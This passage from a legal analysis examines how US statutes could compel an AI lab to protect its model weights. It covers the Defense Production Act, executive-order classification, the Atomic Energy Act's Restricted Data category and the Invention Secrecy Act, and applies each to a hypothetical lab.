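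The act's history also supports the lab's case. The original version included a separate title on requisitioning and condemning property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. That year Congress also changed section 101 to end most government control of civilian markets, except in shortages. A lab could argue that the remaining power to "allocate" does not include an equivalent power to seize property. It could add that when Congress directly addressed the theft of weights, in section 1513 in December 2025, it chose to act through defence contracts.

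The government's critical infrastructure argument also has a gap. The act defines critical infrastructure by the harm its degradation or destruction would cause, but stealing model weights neither degrades nor destroys them, because the lab's own copy keeps working. The government could answer that a stolen model might be used to attack other infrastructure, but a court might think this stretches the definition too far, especially if it applied the major questions doctrine.

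The lab probably has the stronger argument against a direct order to guard its weights. The government would do better to allocate something the lab needs. LawAI suggests that officials could, in theory, distribute scarce AI chips only to companies that meet licensing requirements. Those requirements could include weight security, and they would bind the company receiving the chips, as the conditions on copper did. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that the president could use the act to obtain chips for a public cloud, which also assumes that the act covers chips.

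A chip scheme would still face the limit in subsection (b). If it covered every lab, it would look like control of general distribution, and the president would have to find that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs for chips. Wanting better security at the labs would not support that finding. An order covering one lab's next delivery might avoid the problem. Conditions on rented cloud computing might also avoid it, because cloud computing is more naturally a service than a material, although the act's definition of materials includes some related services. LawAI considers the general idea unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely to happen.

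### Penalties for refusing and protection for obeying

A person who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Wilfully withholding information under section 705 carries the same maximum penalties. The fine would be negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model, but its executives would take the risk of prison more seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that disobeyed the court could face much larger penalties for contempt.

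Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Rozenshtein cites, expects a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. That would avoid prosecution while the judge considered the case. This approach works better against an order to serve a customer, which a lab can stop doing as soon as it wins, than against an order to move its main training work, because the lab cannot easily recover the months it spent on the move.

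Section 707 shields a company from damages and penalties for acts that result from obeying an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A lab that delayed a commercial customer's work to fill a rated order could use this as a defence if the customer sued. It could make the same argument if a formal order required it to remove foreign nationals from a project and they claimed discrimination.

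In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made Agent Orange under rated orders asked the government to reimburse what they had paid to settle veterans' claims. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that section 707 gives companies a defence against liability but does not require the government to reimburse them.

### Money for security and permission to cooperate

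The government could also pay for the protection it wants. Title III of the act authorises loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to strengthen industry. Loan guarantees can cover financing to "create, maintain, expedite, expand, protect, or restore" production or services essential to national defence, and direct loans can fund the protection of capacity. A lab could plausibly seek either one to help fund a hardened site. The Institute for Progress (2025) urged the government to use the act and other powers to support AI security, so that defending against hostile states would make commercial sense.

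Recent spending shows how flexible Title III has become. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025 without specifying its purpose. The Energy Department has set aside up to $425 million of it for 13 coal-fired power plants, and on 19 October 2026 it announced $42 million for a gas pipeline. The Defense Department's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes about $30.4 billion for the act. Officials could also fund a secure data centre as essential to defence if they can justify a pipeline on those grounds.

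Officials must usually find that Title III spending is essential to national defence and notify Congress of larger sums. They ordinarily need an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies to address one shortfall, although the president can waive that requirement in an emergency. A hardened site for training frontier models would probably cost far more than $50 million. LawAI notes that the government can attach conditions to Title III contracts. These could cover vetting and access to the weights, but a lab could avoid them by declining the money.

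Title VII could also make security less burdensome for labs. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements with government approval and gives them a defence against antitrust lawsuits over actions taken to carry out those agreements. The leading labs could use one to adopt the same security rules at the same time. LawAI suggests such agreements for shared safety standards. The government cannot force a lab to join, but a common timetable might persuade companies that would not adopt the upper security levels alone.

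### The hypothetical lab under the act

BIS begins by sending the lab a questionnaire under section 705, asking where the lab keeps the 2-terabyte weights file, how many people can copy it and what would stop them. The lab has little chance of avoiding these questions, although it can ask BIS to keep its answers confidential. Suppose the lab reports that 400 engineers can access the weights, 120 of them foreign nationals.

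The Defense Department then places a rated order for access to the model and attaches the five demands as terms. The lab accepts the part that resembles its normal service and rejects the rest as outside its regular terms. The Commerce Department directs it to accept the whole order. The lab complies under protest and sues, arguing that the Defense Department is using a purchase of services to regulate it.

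Meanwhile, the department places another rated order with a data centre operator that already has a suitable hardened site. The operator rents out such space, so it must give the government priority over other tenants. This could free a site that the lab could not have rented in time, and so make the 90-day deadline achievable. The order would not oblige the lab to put its weights there.

The lab is also waiting for 50,000 new chips. Commerce issues an allocation order that allows the manufacturer to deliver them only if the lab moves its weights to the hardened site, submits the 400 engineers for vetting and takes the foreign nationals off the work. The lab can refuse and keep using its existing chips, but it may then be unable to build its next model. If it rents most of its computing power, similar conditions on the cloud provider would hurt it much sooner.

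Commerce would struggle to carry out the staffing conditions. The act does not provide for background investigations of a private company's employees, so another agency would need authority to conduct them. The allocation clause lacks the exemption for employment contracts that applies to rated orders, but the lab could still cite that exemption as evidence that Congress did not want the government to manage private workforces. A condition forbidding the lab to publish its research would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because the government would be using access to chips to restrain speech.

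| Demand | Section 705 | Rated order | Conditions on chips or cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on security | Yes, most safely in a single survey | Reports on the service ordered | Possible |
| House the weights in a hardened site | No | Can free a site, but probably cannot force the move | Arguable |
| Vet staff | Can ask who has access | Doubtful, with no procedure for checks | Arguable, but needs another agency |
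| Bar foreign nationals | Can ask how many have access | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Keep research secret | No | Details of the order itself at most | Weak |

### The expiry date and the reform bill

Most of the act is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed it for only months at a time. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* shows that a 2018 law extended it to 30 September 2025. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that Congress missed that deadline and the main powers lapsed for about six weeks, until a new law revived them in November. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 then moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026.

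The latest extension, in the stopgap spending law H.R. 6500, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), so the Energy Department could still use the act for its pipeline award in October.

| Law | Main powers extended to |
|---|---|
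| Defence authorisation act signed in 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| Spending law of November 2025, after the lapse | 30 January 2026 |
| Defence authorisation act of December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| H.R. 6500, signed in September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

A few provisions have no expiry date, including the immunity in section 707 and the voluntary agreements in section 708. Section 705 is less clear, because its wording allows the president to collect information for two years after the act ends, but the expiry clause does not list it among the exceptions. Rated orders have a partial substitute in the Selective Service Act of 1948, which an older text of the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the regulation on rated orders, also cites. The 1948 act covers articles and materials for the exclusive use of the armed forces, which would exclude a model that the lab sells to the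 public.

If the government ordered the lab in early December 2026 to move its weights within 90 days, the deadline would fall about 12 weeks after the act's main powers expire. Unless Congress renewed those powers, the lab could argue that the order had lapsed before the work was due.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 7688, would renew the Defense Production Act for longer, until 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41–0 in April. Its sponsor, Warren Davidson, also offered it in June as an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the House text of the next defence authorisation act. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a companion bill.

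The bill would narrow Title I. The president can currently justify an order as "necessary or appropriate" to national defence, and the bill would remove "or appropriate". It would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency before the government could control the general distribution of a material. The bill places this emergency test in subsection (b), so a rated order to a single lab would not need an emergency, although the Congressional Research Service describes the test as applying to all uses of Title I. Controls on civilian distribution would end after a year, but could be extended once, by 180 days.

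Other changes would raise the maximum fine under Title I from $10,000 to $100,000 and let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If officials applied that power to AI, they could set aside the grounds for refusal in 15 CFR 700.13(c), and a lab would lose its simplest defence against a rated order for something it does not normally sell.

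## Classifying information that a private company created

The Defense Production Act gives officials little power to keep a lab's research secret. The government protects its own secrets through classification, which formally restricts information to approved people. If officials could classify a lab's model weights, the people handling them and the sites storing them would need clearance, which would meet most of the five demands. Two legal systems allow classification. Executive Order 13526 covers most military, diplomatic and intelligence secrets, but only if the government owns or controls the information, or it was produced by or for the government. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear secrets, whoever creates them.

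### The ownership test in Executive Order 13526

President Barack Obama signed the order in December 2009. Its text, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets four conditions for classifying information:

1. An official with "original classification authority" makes the decision. The president, the vice president and designated agency heads have this authority and can delegate it in writing.
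2. The information belongs to the federal government, was "produced by or for" it, or is under its control.
3. It concerns at least one of eight subjects, which include military plans, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
4. The official finds that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

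The weights of a leading model could easily meet three of these conditions. If a model can find unknown flaws in military software, for example, an official could describe in a sentence the damage a hostile state would do with a stolen copy. But the second condition excludes a model that a lab trains with its own money, staff and computers. The order also includes that condition in its definition of "information", so the lab's weights don't count as information under the order.

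The order also forbids officials to classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". A lab could argue that a new training method is basic research, but the government could respond that foreign militaries would want it. Officials must leave information unclassified if they significantly doubt the need for secrecy, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce that rule in court.

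The order still set the classification rules in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). No amendment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the ownership test. A lab that lawfully held classified information could challenge the classification and eventually appeal to an interagency panel. That panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because agencies missed their own deadlines.

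The ownership test comes from an executive order, so a president could remove it without Congress. Doing so would give the government little power over an unwilling lab. The order's sanctions are mainly reprimands, suspensions and loss of access, and they apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. The president would need a statute to bind a company outside those groups, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in the steel seizure case.

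The Nuclear Regulatory Commission met the same obstacle in the late 1970s, when it wanted to keep secret how private power plants guarded their nuclear material. According to Quist's history of the classification system, *Security Classification of Information*, the executive order of the time let the commission classify government programmes for protecting such material, but not private ones. The commission asked Congress for a specific power and received it in 1980.

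The ownership test also helps explain how the government handled AI research on encryption in 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the labs to pause it. Cryptology is on the executive order's list of subjects, but this research was the labs' own. The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The order alone could not impose that requirement on private research, so the agency would need the labs' agreement or another law.

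### What would bring weights under government control

The government can meet the ownership test by acquiring a stake in the weights. Some ways of doing so are much more secure than others.

| Route | What officials could classify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to train a model | The finished weights, as information produced for the government | The lab must agree, and the government must pay |
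| Joint development | The government's contribution and any weights that incorporate it | The lab's earlier models stay outside unless the agreement covers them |
| Purchase | The weights, if the government buys the rights to them | A licence to use one copy is not ownership |
| Seizure | The weights, once the government has them | Seizure needs its own statute, and the owner can claim compensation |
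| Evaluation | The government's tests and results | Testing a model gives no say over who else may have it |
| Hosting a copy | Government data, and weights retrained on that data | The contract determines what rights come with the copy |

Evaluation became the most pressing of these in June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists classified benchmarking of AI models among its measures. The White House text gave the Treasury, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and others 60 days to develop tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities. Defense One (2026) reported that the order encourages labs to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline.

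A government lawyer might argue that a model on an agency's test machines is under the agency's control. The outcome would depend on the meaning of "control", which Obama's order doesn't define. The White House order that governed classification from 1995 defined it as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. Under that definition, the lab would win because no agency originated the weights. Without it, the government could argue that physical possession is enough. The attorney general can interpret Obama's order when an agency head asks, so the executive branch could adopt the broader reading and leave the lab to challenge it.

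The lab would still have the better case, because it lends the model for a test and keeps the right to sell it to anyone else. The June order also forbids agencies to require licenses or preclearance for AI products, as Defense One notes, and classifying a model after testing it would be very similar. The testing may already be less voluntary than it looks. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, but complying with such requests does not give the government legal control of a lab's weights.

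Hosting a copy on a government network is a slightly stronger basis, since the agency decides who uses that copy. However, classification under the order applies to information regardless of its physical form. If officials could classify the hosted copy because they held it, the same decision would cover the file on the lab's own servers. Any company that lent the government a document could then lose control of the original. A lab can reduce the risk with a contract term stating that hosting gives the government no rights over the underlying weights.

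After an evaluation, the NSA might also give the lab's engineers a classified report on how the model broke into a military network. If they used the report to retrain the model, the government could argue that the retrained weights are classified too, like those in the cleared annex. A careful lab would keep such reports away from the people who train its models.

### Restricted Data and private inventors

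The Atomic Energy Act has no ownership test. Congress passed the first version in 1946, a year after the atomic bombings of Japan, and replaced it in 1954. The act creates a category called Restricted Data, which includes "all data concerning" any of these subjects, unless officials have declassified the data or moved it to another category:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium
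- the use of that material to produce energy

This definition depends on what the data is about, so it covers a private physicist's notebook as well as a weapons laboratory's files. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified" because it needs no official decision to become secret. Quist points out that someone without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. An early draft of the 1946 act would have left basic science unrestricted and controlled only related technical information, but legislators found the line between the two too hard to draw and controlled both.

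The Department of Energy administers the Restricted Data category under 10 CFR Part 1045, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). When assessing new information, the director of the department's classification office asks whether the subject fits the definition of Restricted Data and whether unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director starts from a list of information presumed to be Restricted Data, such as detailed designs of nuclear explosives, and a list of information presumed to be unclassified, such as mathematics, theoretical physics and engineering. The director then weighs seven criteria, including how widely known the information is, whether it would help a state or terrorist group build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains, the director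 cannot classify the information.

Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify information that someone generated without a government contract. That official must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though the notice need not give any details.

It is unclear whether private information becomes secret when someone creates it or when the secretary classifies it. Part 1045 presumes that new information that meets the definition of Restricted Data is classified until officials decide. Quist, commenting on the 1998 version of the rule, argued that the act lets officials only recognise and declassify Restricted Data, not create it. On that view, a lab could break the law before any official had examined its model. Part 1045 also requires anyone who plans to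 publish material that may contain Restricted Data to have the department review it first, which could apply to a lab about to release its model's weights.

In May 2026, the Department of Energy tried to make Part 1045 expire after five years unless the secretary extended it (*Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026). The department withdrew the measure on 9 July after critical comments, but a companion proposal remains, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 expired, the act's definition would still apply, but the secretary would no longer have to make the decision personally unless a new rule restored that requirement.

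### Private work the government has classified

On 26 June 2001, the secretary of energy classified certain privately generated information about SILEX, a process that uses lasers to separate isotopes, a step in enriching uranium. Quist describes this as the first such decision under the 1998 rule. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, called it the only time the government had used this power, but later published a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who headed the department's classification office, had recalled at least one other case, involving a different laser method of separating isotopes. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, remembered that in the early 1970s officials also considered some laser fusion technology from KMS Fusion, a private company, to be classified.

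Both officials relied on memory, so the exact number of cases is uncertain. Weston-Dawkes also described a long history of officials approaching private companies about work that might need classification. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the department's predecessor, published a notice telling anyone working on isotope separation to contact it once they had demonstrated a process.

Private parties often complied when officials simply asked. In March 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s, the commission asked four companies to stop research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and they did. These requests carried more weight than a request to an AI lab would, because a nuclear statute plainly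 covered the subject. No known case involves software or a general-purpose technology with a minor nuclear use.

### *United States v. Progressive*

The government has sued only one private party to keep Restricted Data secret. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public information and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The Atomic Energy Act lets the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone about to violate it, so the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication.

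The government's lawyers accepted that much of the science was public, according to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis from Princeton University. But the lawyers said the danger lay in explaining "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. He thought delaying the magazine would do less harm than a mistake that might help another country build a hydrogen bomb.

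The act punishes people who disclose Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. Zhang and Henderson observe that once Warren found the information dangerous, he seems to have assumed that the magazine had "reason to believe" this. If another court followed him, the government would have an easier case against an AI lab, particularly one that has published warnings about its own models. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that frontier models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

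*The Progressive* appealed, but others published essentially the same information before the appeals court ruled. The government then dropped the case, and the injunction ended. As a result, no higher court has decided whether the government may constitutionally apply the born-secret rule to an unwilling publisher. Warren's decision was preliminary and does not bind other judges. It also concerned information that, according to Secrecy News, the government had already generated and classified, so it is less relevant to a new private discovery.

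### Can model weights contain a bomb design?

Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights of an AI model might themselves be born secret, depending on whether the developer publishes them. If people can retrieve nuclear information from published weights, the weights, or at least the part that holds the information, could be Restricted Data from the moment training put it there. If users can reach the model only through the developer's servers, and the developer can filter its answers, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data.

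That distinction fits the act's ban on disclosure better than its definition of Restricted Data. A filter may stop a model from giving a customer a bomb design, but it does not change what the weights contain, and a thief who stole the weights would remove the filter. Part 1045 defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A government lawyer could argue that weights reveal a design if someone can get one by running the model, with or without the filter.

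The strength of this argument depends on how the model arrives at the design. If the model memorised a leaked weapons document during training and can reproduce it, the weights are much like an encoded copy of the document. If the model combines scattered public facts into something new, the government can cite *Progressive* and a provision in Part 1045 that allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts. The government's case is weakest if the model works out a design from general physics. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work. It did not treat everything Phillips knew about physics as Restricted Data, and a lab could argue that a model's knowledge of physics should be treated the same way.

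Even in the first case, the classification would be hard to limit to the secret information. Officials normally separate the secret part of a document so that the rest can circulate, and Part 1045 encourages them to put the secret part in a classified addendum. Engineers usually can't do this with a model's weights, because its knowledge of a subject may be spread across a large share of them. The department would probably have to classify the whole file to protect a tiny part of what it contains. The lab could object that this is too broad, since Part 1045 also forbids officials to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection for national security or non-proliferation reasons.

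### Copies already sold or published

If the weights of a model already in commercial use were found to contain Restricted Data, the lab would have to withdraw the model or persuade the Department of Energy to declassify what it contained. Cloud companies may run copies in dozens of data centres without clearances for the sites or the people who maintain them. Copies on foreign servers would also be a problem, because the Atomic Energy Act bars exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations except under special arrangements.

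If the developer had published the weights, it would be impossible to withdraw them. An unauthorised release does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, so in principle thousands of people could have classified matter on their computers. However, the department has reasons not to pursue them. One of its criteria for classification is whether information is so widely known that classifying it would make the whole system look absurd. Officials with access to Restricted Data must also avoid confirming that something in public circulation is accurate or secret, because confirmation can do more damage than silence. For example, if the department issued a notice identifying a particular model, foreign weapons programmes would know which one to download.

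The power is therefore much more useful before release than after. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and to give developers a formal way to have models checked. They note that private conversations with officials might work for a few large labs, but smaller developers will reach the same capabilities later and may not know whom to ask.

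### An AI version of Restricted Data

Because the existing category covers only nuclear information, some writers have considered a similar one for AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a scheme in which Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify forms of AI research, including private research. Researchers could publish sensitive findings only after the government declassified them, and publishing earlier would carry penalties similar to those for disclosing other classified information. Mark and Scher pair this with government approval for releasing dangerous models. They call both policies sound but do not specifically endorse prioritising either.

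The first argument for such a law is that a hostile state that learns how a lab trained its model may be able to build its own, even if the lab guards the weights. Mark and Scher compare advances in algorithms to nuclear science and computer chips to fissile material. They also cite a wartime example that Quist describes in more detail. In 1940, scientists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor, and this may have changed the course of the German programme. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

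The circumstances in this example were also very favourable. Few scientists worked on nuclear fission, and most of those in America and Britain were willing to cooperate. The result was new, and the enemy happened to make a mistake. AI research has many more participants, including strong Chinese labs that could discover a method independently. Mark and Scher acknowledge that scientists had already published the basic physics behind the bomb.

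Classifying privately created information raises a serious First Amendment objection. Mark and Scher conclude that the amendment probably does not protect model weights, but that it does protect academic research and probably protects commercial research to a lesser degree. They regard a ban on publishing such research as a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government persuaded one judge to block publication of a hydrogen bomb design. A ban on publishing a paper about more efficient training would be harder to defend, because the danger depends on what someone later builds with it.

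Congress would also struggle to define the category. "Data concerning the design of advanced AI models" would cover university courses, chip manuals and much ordinary software engineering. Congress gave up trying to separate basic science from nuclear technology in 1946, but the government already controlled that field. Congress loosened the rules in 1954, partly because companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and the Atomic Energy Commission then created permits that gave businesses access to some Restricted Data. An AI law would have to accommodate a large commercial industry from the start.

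Secrecy can also slow the work it protects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, told its staff only what they needed for their own tasks, and Quist records at least one significant delay as a result. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can use AI models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps than on controlling information. Phillips had similarly argued that his own design showed the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium.

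Congress set a narrower precedent in 1980, when it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission protect details of how companies guard nuclear material and vital equipment, such as the security measures at a power station. The commission can forbid disclosure that "could reasonably be expected to" have a significant adverse effect by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely. Congress rejected the weaker wording "could have" because it would have let the commission withhold information without showing any probability of harm. It also rejected "is likely to", which would have required a better than even chance of harm.

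A similar law for AI could keep a lab's security plans secret without restricting its research, so it would raise fewer free-speech problems. But it would not require the lab to improve those plans. The nuclear law works alongside a licensing system that sets security standards, and American AI labs have no equivalent licence.

### The hypothetical lab under both systems

The hypothetical lab agrees to let government testers examine its unreleased model for 30 days. The testers find that the model can break into a military logistics network and that, with its filters off, it will produce a detailed design for part of a nuclear weapon.

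The Defense Department classifies its report on the network attack as Secret and then tries to classify the model's weights. The lab's lawyer replies that the lab trained the model itself and that the testing agreement gave the government no ownership or control. The lawyer's argument is much stronger, and the government can require protection only for its report. Lab staff would need clearances to read the report.

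The nuclear finding gives the government more power. The secretary of energy signs a decision that the weights contain Restricted Data, and the department publishes a short notice that identifies neither the lab nor the model. The 2-terabyte file must stay at an approved site. Of the 400 engineers with access, the 120 foreign nationals lose it, and the 280 Americans cannot work on the file again until they have clearances, so work on the model stops.

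| Demand | Executive Order 13526 | Atomic Energy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report on security | No general duty | A subpoena could cover nuclear outputs, but probably not security in general |
| House the weights in a hardened site | Only if the government owns, commissioned or controls them | Yes, if they contain or reveal Restricted Data |
| Vet staff | Only for access to such weights or other classified information | Yes, on the same condition |
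| Bar foreign nationals | Nearly all, on the same condition | Nearly all, on the same condition |
| Keep research secret | Only research in which the government has a stake | Nuclear information, but not general training methods |

The lab can challenge the secretary's decision, but retraining the model may be quicker. The lab resumes training from a version saved before the model was trained on a large collection of nuclear engineering papers, leaves the papers out, and asks the department to test the result. If the new model cannot produce the design, the department no longer has a basis for treating its weights as Restricted Data. The 120 foreign nationals can return, and the lab can store the new weights wherever it likes, even though the model is as good as before at breaking into military networks.

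## Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid a private inventor to disclose an invention, but only after someone applies for a patent on it. The Act covers inventions in any field, including AI, even if the government neither paid for the work nor owns any of it. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, can make private work secret only if it concerns nuclear weapons, materials or energy.

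### From application to secrecy order

Sections 181 to 188 of the patent law, in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, set out the procedure:

1. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application when it arrives, including the provisional ones that inventors file to secure an early date.
2. If the commissioner of patents thinks publication might harm national security, the office lets defence agencies inspect the application. These include the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments.
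3. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, it notifies the commissioner, who must then issue a secrecy order.
4. The order lasts for a year. The commissioner must renew it each year if the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy.

Secrecy orders issued during a war last until a year after the fighting ends, and those issued during a declared national emergency can last until six months after the emergency ends.

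While an order is in force, examiners with security clearances continue to assess the application, but the office cannot grant the patent. The applicant can petition the office to lift the order. According to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the office forwards petitions to the relevant defence agency, so the agency that wanted the secrecy usually decides whether to end it. If the agency refuses, the applicant has 60 days to appeal to the secretary of commerce. USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to lift orders and 20 to modify them or permit some disclosure.

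The applicant can claim compensation for the harm the order causes and for any government use of the invention, but only after the patent office says it would have granted the patent if not for the order. If the applicant and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency can pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair. The applicant can then sue for the rest under the U.S. Code.

An applicant who discloses the invention in breach of the order can lose the right to a patent and all claims against the government. Anyone who knows about the order and wilfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

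Inventors cannot avoid the screening by applying abroad first. For an invention made in the United States, they need a foreign-filing licence to apply in another country, unless six months have passed since they applied to the USPTO and no secrecy order is in force. An application to the USPTO counts as a request for this licence, and most applicants receive one without difficulty. An inventor who files abroad without a licence can lose the American patent and is subject to the same criminal penalties as someone who breaches a secrecy order.

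### What the different orders forbid

USPTO's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2023) describes three types of order:

- Type I works like an export control. It covers unclassified technology with military or space uses, and lets the owner use the information widely at home and apply for patents in 18 allied countries.
- Type II covers information that is classified or could be. It applies to owners who already have a security agreement with the Defense Department, and makes them handle the invention under the rules for cleared contractors.
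- Type III, the general order, covers everything else. It forbids disclosure to anyone without the commissioner's written consent, though it often comes with a permit that relaxes this.

All three types of order cover the invention as well as the application, so an applicant under a general order cannot describe the idea at a conference or in a blog post. Abandoning the application does not end the order. The applicant may persuade the agency to lift it by deleting the sensitive details, if the application still explains the invention adequately without them.

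According to the manual, the orders also require owners to keep the subject matter under "adequate protection" and prevent unauthorised access. The contractor rules specify what that means for Type II orders, but the manual sets no standard for buildings, guards or computer networks under the other types.

### How many orders exist, and who receives them

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, a collection of documents and statistics, reports 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Earlier USPTO figures also show how many new orders went to private inventors, those who were neither government employees nor contractors.

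| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 49 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 43 |

Across those three years, private inventors received about 39 per cent of new orders. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a lower total, about 50 orders a year out of 600,000 applications. On either count, fewer than one application in 4,000 results in an order.

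Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these orders cover AI. Most seem to involve military technology, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has not released its current criteria. In 2012, the USPTO asked for comments on whether it should also withhold patents to protect the country's economic security, but the Act still refers only to national security.

An order against a private inventor is a prior restraint, but no court has struck down the Act on that ground. In 2014, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued over a secrecy order that the Air Force had requested, arguing that it violated their freedom of speech. The government lifted the order before a federal court in Michigan considered the argument, and the court ruled that the inventors could no longer raise it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government then paid them $63,000 to settle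 their compensation claim. Agencies can avoid a constitutional ruling by lifting the challenged order whenever they are willing to let the invention be disclosed.

### Why the Act fits model weights badly

A lab can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for a description that lets other specialists reproduce the invention, and the USPTO normally publishes that description 18 months after filing. A lab that wants to keep a training method from its rivals therefore has good reason to treat it as a trade secret instead. Trade secret protection requires no government approval and lasts as long as the method stays secret.

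Even a lab that seeks patents would have no reason to include its weights. An application for a training method describes the steps, which specialists can follow without a copy of the resulting model. The weights are also a poor subject for a patent because they are a long list of numbers, and the law protects things such as processes and machines.

A secrecy order on a method might still affect the weights indirectly. The Act forbids disclosure of "material information" about the secret invention, and the structure of a weights file may reveal a model's architecture. If an order covered the architecture, the government could argue that the lab must not publish the weights. That would matter to a lab planning to release its model for anyone to download, but much less to one that sells access through its own servers, because its customers never see the file.

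The Act is also poorly designed to prevent theft. Its criminal penalties apply to people who wilfully disclose an invention. If a lab neglected its security and a foreign intelligence service copied its files as a result, the lab would not have committed that offence.

### Patents on training methods, chips and security hardware

AI companies patent some of their methods. Google holds a patent on the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models. It filed its first application in late May 2017, and its researchers published the design about three weeks later. A secrecy order could have stopped publication only if officials had recognised the idea's importance within those weeks and concluded that a method for translating languages threatened national security.

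Chips are a more natural target, because their designers often rely on patents and the military has an interest in them. But most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, which is not among the 18 countries where a Type I order lets applicants file. A strict order could prevent a chip from being built at all by stopping its designer from giving the manufacturer the necessary details.

The Act could also hinder security improvements at the labs. Suppose an engineer invents a device that limits how fast data can leave the servers holding model weights. A secrecy order might keep foreign spies from learning how to defeat the device, but it would also stop the engineer from offering it to other labs without a permit. To get a general permit for routine disclosures, a company must ordinarily show that the recipients have suitable security clearances, which many AI engineers lack.

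### Cryptographers and the NSA in 1978

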